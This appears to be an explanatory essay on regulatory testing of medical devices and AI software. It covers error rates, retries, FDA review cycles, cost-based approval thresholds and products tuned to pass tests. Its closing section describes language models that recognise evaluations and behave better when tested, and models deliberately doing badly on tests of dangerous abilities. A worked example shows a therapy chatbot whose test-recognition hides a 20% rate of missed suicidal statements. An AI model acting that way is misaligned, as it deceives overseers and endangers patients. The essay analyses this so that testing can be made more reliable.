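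Errors build up faster still if the company has to prove that it meets every condition. The IDx-DR trial had to succeed on both sensitivity and specificity. A good device with a 90% chance of passing each of two such tests has an 81% chance of passing both, if the results are unrelated. If the company had to prove adequate accuracy separately in 20 patient groups, the chance of passing in all of them would be only 12%. The authority could instead refuse the device for a clear failure in any group and ask for more data where the result is undecided.

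### Trying again

An unacceptable design with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.9^5) and a 65% chance within ten, if nobody fixes it between attempts. Retries help acceptable designs even more. The acceptable designs that the 20 tests wrongly rejected a third of the time will almost all pass within five attempts.

The 41% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If the test always misses one type of fault, the 10% of bad designs with that fault pass on the first attempt and the rest fail every time, so retrying doesn't let any more through. Real tests probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

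An authority can limit the damage by keeping track of earlier attempts. Suppose again that 30% of designs are acceptable, and that acceptable designs pass 98% of the time and unacceptable ones 10% of the time. A design that passes on its first attempt has an 81% chance of being acceptable. If the authority knows only that the design passed at some point in five attempts, the chance is 51%. If it knows that the same unchanged design failed four times before it passed, the design is almost certainly unacceptable. The FDA requires a company to cite the number of its earlier 510(k), which links a new application to the failures that came before it.

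All this changes if the company repairs the design, because the earlier failures then concern a different product. Suppose unacceptable designs fail once, and their makers submit them again:

| Share of failed designs that makers truly repaired | Chance that a design is acceptable if it passes the second time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 91% |

A company can also respond by narrowing its claims, as MelaFind's maker did, or by supplying new evidence. New evidence is a proper answer if it addresses the doubt that led to the refusal. But a company that runs the same trial three times and submits only the best result is retrying, even if each trial was honest. The authority therefore needs to see the unsuccessful trials as well.

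### What the FDA's review cycles can't tell us

The FDA's neurological office averaged 1.75 review cycles per decision on 510(k) applications from fiscal 2025, according to the agency's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The average covers 329 decisions. A new cycle normally begins when a company answers a request for more information. The count starts only after the FDA accepts an application for review, so it leaves out repeated attempts to pass the initial completeness check. Across the whole FDA, 281 applications from that year failed their first check, and the FDA later accepted 243 of them.

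An average of 1.75 cycles means that at most 75% of the applications needed a second cycle, and fewer if some needed three. At least 60% of the companies spent 22 days or more responding, so the true share is probably between 60% and 75%. Most applications therefore got another attempt, but the average doesn't show what the companies did with it. An extra cycle counts the same whether a company redesigned an electrode, ran a missing test on its existing electrode, or rewrote a confusing paragraph.

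The response times are only weak evidence of whether companies changed their devices. A fifth of the companies took 140 days or more, which is long enough to change a device and test it again, but also long enough to repeat a trial or wait for a laboratory.

The radiology office averaged 1.82 cycles, the most of any office, and had the lowest rate of devices found not substantially equivalent (NSE). Its reviewers may be good at getting companies to fix their products, or companies in that field may keep answering until the reviewers have no questions left, and either explanation would fit these figures.

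The average also leaves out a company that files a new 510(k) after an NSE decision, because the new application restarts the cycle count. To distinguish repairs from retries, the FDA could record whether the company changed the device, the claims, the evidence or only the explanation between cycles, and link each new application to any earlier refusal.

### When refusing costs less than approving

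No authority can avoid both kinds of error, so it has to decide how much each one matters. Let C_r be the cost of a false rejection, C_p the cost of a false pass, and p the chance that the design is unacceptable. If the authority refuses, it makes a mistake only when the design is acceptable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_r. If it approves, the expected cost is p × C_p. Refusing is cheaper when

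(1 − p) × C_r < p × C_p, or p > C_r / (C_r + C_p)

If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the authority should refuse any design with more than a 10% chance of being unacceptable, including one that is 85% likely to be acceptable. Refusing can be the right decision, but it is far from a clear finding that the design is unsafe. If the authority declared all such designs unsafe, it would be wrong 85% of the time.

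A clear negative result can justify refusing a design even when people disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is. A design that failed the first section's test had a 98% chance of being unacceptable. By this rule, refusing it is right unless a false rejection is more than about 47 times as bad as a false pass.

The harm from a false rejection depends on what patients will use instead. Suppose that 30 patients a year die with the existing treatment, and that a new device would reduce that to 10 if it is acceptable but raise it to 60 if it is not. A false rejection then causes 20 extra deaths a year and a false pass causes 30, so the authority should refuse the device if the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds 40%. Now suppose that the device and the evidence are the same, but only 12 patients a year die with the existing treatment. A false rejection then causes 2 extra deaths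 a year and a false pass causes 48, which lowers the threshold to 4%.

If the existing treatment killed 70 patients a year, even the unacceptable device would save 10 of them. An authority might still refuse it in the hope that a company will soon offer something better, but it should then admit that patients will die in the meantime.

An authority can limit the harm from a false pass by withdrawing the device if somebody notices the problem. With the older mammography software, it took nine years for anyone to show the problem. A false rejection may last even longer, because nobody collects data on a device that patients never receive.

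The rule also leaves out an option the authority usually has, which is to ask for more data before saying yes or no. This makes sense if the data could change the decision and the delay does little harm.

### Are the FDA's thresholds too strict?

Knowledge at Wharton's *The Just Right Zone for Medical Device Regulation* explains that some critics think the FDA's device rules keep helpful treatments from patients, while others think the agency lets dangerous devices onto the market. A few researchers have tried to settle the dispute by estimating the costs.

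In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat applied this reasoning to drugs. Drug trials usually allow at most a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. They calculated that the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapies, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the usual limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

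Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), an earlier version, shows where such numbers come from. It assumes that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that both are equally likely before the trial. It uses data on deaths and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, and scores the harm of side effects at 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as costly as approving one that doesn't. By the rule above, the authority should refuse only if it is more than 91% sure that the drug doesn't work. (The limit of roughly 28% measures something else, namely how often an ineffective drug would pass the trial.)

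Of the 25 diseases in that version, 20 had a best limit above 2.5%, including cirrhosis at 16.6%. The five below 2.5% were prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These are common diseases with low severity scores, partly because treatments already exist.

The stricter limit for prostate cancer is an argument for larger trials, not for refusing more drugs on the evidence the FDA gets now. The model calculates the limit together with the trial size, and its recommended size for prostate cancer is 2,414 patients in each group. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would need 1,345. At that size, the same costs would give a limit of about 4%, which is looser than 2.5%.

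The looser limit for pancreatic cancer depends on how many candidate drugs work. If half do, about 22% of the drugs approved under a 27.9% limit would be useless. If only one in ten works, 72% would be useless under the same limit, and the best limit would have to be stricter. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using results from earlier trials to improve on the assumption of one half. Their estimate of the harm from an ineffective drug leaves out the patients it might draw away from trials of better ones. Still, using the same 2.5% limit for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it and for one that most patients survive is hard to defend.

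Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, estimated the losses from wrong decisions by asking heart-failure patients to choose between imaginary devices that offered different amounts of extra life at different risks. They then considered a hypothetical device that, if it worked, would add a year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it worked, it would raise the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the risk of complications by ten points. They measured the loss from a false rejection relative to standard care, so it includes the harm of keeping an inferior treatment.

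Patients judged a false pass to be 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection. Even so, the best limit on the chance of a false pass in a trial of 1,200 patients was 3.2%, slightly looser than the usual 2.5%. The usual limit is right for a trial of that size only if a false pass is nearly five times as bad as a false rejection.

Patients disagreed a good deal. The best limit was 9.4% for a group that was more willing to take risks and included more people who already had a heart device. The more cautious patients wouldn't have wanted the device even if it worked, so for them the authority should refuse it without a trial. The limit is also sensitive to the assumed rise in complications. It would be 7.7% if complications rose by 5 points instead of 10, and 1.3% if they rose by 12.5 points.

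Device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and employees of both were among its authors. The makers' interest in looser limits is a reason for caution, although Chaudhuri and colleagues also report the results that favour stricter ones. One limit can't suit both groups of patients. An authority could approve such a device with clear information about its risks and let patients decide, provided they and their doctors understand the evidence.

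In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, the economists Grennan and Town (2020) used the difference between American and European rules to estimate the value of testing medical devices. More testing delays a device and makes it more expensive to introduce, but doctors and patients learn more about it. In their model, the amount of testing the US required was indistinguishable from the best policy, and Europe would have gained from requiring more.

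Their summary on the London School of Economics blogs gives figures for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open. More testing before sale would have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3% to 7%, and the best trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required. Without any testing, the European market would have shrunk considerably, because doctors wouldn't have adopted stents they had no reason to trust. Strict rules can therefore help good products as well as keep out bad ones. Europe also benefited from American testing, and would have lost 6.4% if the US had tested as little as Europe did.

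Grennan and Town also found that monitoring after sale could increase the benefit. But stents are well suited to monitoring because a blocked artery is hard to miss. None of these studies examined AI software, whose failures can be much harder to notice.

### Designs tuned to the test

The examples so far assume that designs stay the same during testing, but companies learn what the tests contain and adjust their products. Suppose they learn exactly what is in the first section's test. They then change half of the unacceptable designs that would have failed, so that these pass but are still unacceptable. The pass rate for unacceptable designs rises from 60% to 80%. A design that passes now has a 34% chance of being acceptable instead of 41%, only slightly above the 30% before the test. A design that fails has a 4% chance instead of 2%, so failing is still a good reason to refuse it.

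Tuning a design to pass a test does no harm if the test checks the required property itself. A company that adds a second sensor only because the rules forbid relying on one has still built a safer aircraft. Tuning becomes a problem when the test covers only a sample of the behaviour the authority wants to know about, as with the two models that scored almost perfectly only on the published NOHARM cases.

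A company can tune a product this way without meaning to. Suppose it makes 20 versions of its software, each of which truly detects 80% of cases, and tests each one on the same 200 diseased patients. If the versions' results are unrelated, the best of them will appear to detect about 85% on average. The company may sincerely believe that this version is better and submit it. A trial with new patients would show a figure of about 80%, but repeating the trial with the same patients would not correct the error. The same problem arises when an authority lets companies retake the same hidden test, because each result reveals a little more about its contents.

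### Software that recognises a test

Some products behave differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and fully control pollution only during them. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because tests often have an artificial style.

AI developers and outside testers have reported that some recent models recognise evaluations. Models have written in their reasoning that a situation was probably a test, and in some experiments they distinguished test conversations from real ones much better than chance. Some also behaved better when they appeared to think they were being tested. Most of this evidence comes from safety tests of general-purpose models, not from medical devices. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide, because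 the model may recognise a test without mentioning it or suspect one when a real patient is typing.

Suppose a therapy chatbot recognises 90% of test conversations and always responds well in those. In all other conversations, it misses 20% of statements of suicidal intent. Testers will measure a failure rate of 2%, but the rate for real patients will be 20%. In 50 test conversations about suicide, the testers have a 36% chance of seeing no failures. If the chatbot couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about 1 in 70,000.

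A failure loses much less of its value than a pass when the chatbot can recognise tests. If it misses the danger in a test despite that ability, it will probably do at least as badly with patients. However, a model might answer carelessly because it thinks the patient is fictional, or deliberately do badly in a test of a dangerous ability. Testers can check for the first problem by making the conversation more realistic and seeing whether the model still fails.

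Making tests more realistic also makes a pass more reliable, but testers can't be sure that the model no longer distinguishes the tests from real use. Reviewing real conversations, with the patients' consent, gives better evidence, but only once the chatbot is in use. An authority would therefore have to start with a small number of patients and have a person ready to step in.
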